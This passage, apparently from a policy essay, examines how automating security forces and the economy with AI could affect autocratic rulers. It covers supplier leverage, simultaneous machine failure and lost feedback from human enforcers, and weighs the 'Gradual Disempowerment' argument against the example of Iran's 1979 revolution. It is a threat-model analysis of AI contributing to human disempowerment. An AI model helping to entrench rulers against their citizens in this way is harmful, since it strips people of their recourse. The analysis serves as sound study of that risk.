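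Suppliers would gain power over a ruler who imported automated security forces. Uganda depends on Huawei for cameras, and a government can survive losing those. If foreign machines guarded the capital, the supplier's government could threaten to withhold updates in a dispute over debts or military bases. It could also decide who won a quarrel over the succession by choosing whose orders the machines would accept.

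Machines can also fail together. Suppose machine units replace six of a ruler's ten human units, and there is a one-in-ten chance that hackers or a faulty update disable all six machine units during a crisis. The ruler's chance of surviving the crisis falls from 1.00 to 0.90, because the four remaining human units cannot do the work of six. If he had kept all ten human units as a reserve, it would be about 0.96. But a ruler who has had no trouble for a decade will be tempted to cut that reserve.

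Automating enforcement could also leave a ruler hearing less from below. Frantz and colleagues note that dictators have always struggled to learn what people think, since repression makes people hide their views. They expect technology to help, and cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption so that Beijing can watch its officials. But human enforcers also tell a ruler things he does not want to know. In 1989 Xu Qinxian told his superiors that the protests were a political problem. They ignored him, but a robot would not have raised the matter at all. Cameras can show a ruler where people are gathering, but not that his policy is wrong, and if he no longer fears refusal he has less reason to ask. He may then keep a bad policy, such as a lockdown or a ruinous war, for longer.

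### Would he still need the people?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower change that nobody has to plot. It argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even autocracies have had to invest in education and the rule of law, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. If AI also ran the security forces, the government could stop protests early, and people would no longer have revolution as a last resort.

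Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and stop this. They answer that each remedy can create a new dependence. If citizens ask the state to share out the wealth that AI produces, for example, they depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also reject the hope that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

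Their argument rests on theory and historical comparison, and the history is less clear than they suggest. They use oil revenue as their example of income that frees a government from its citizens, but the Shah of Iran lost power despite having oil money and a large army. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and the monarchy fell in February 1979 after the army declared itself neutral. Loyal machines might have replaced the soldiers, but the government would still have needed the striking workers to produce oil.

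Strikes, boycotts and refusals by civil servants are among the nonviolent methods that Stephan and Chenoweth studied, and they can defeat a government that still controls the streets. Strikes will also lose their power once machines run the oil fields, as Kulveit and colleagues could argue, but that requires a country to automate most of its economy, not just its police. Until then, a ruler with a fully automated security force could clear every protest and would still have to persuade people to go to work.
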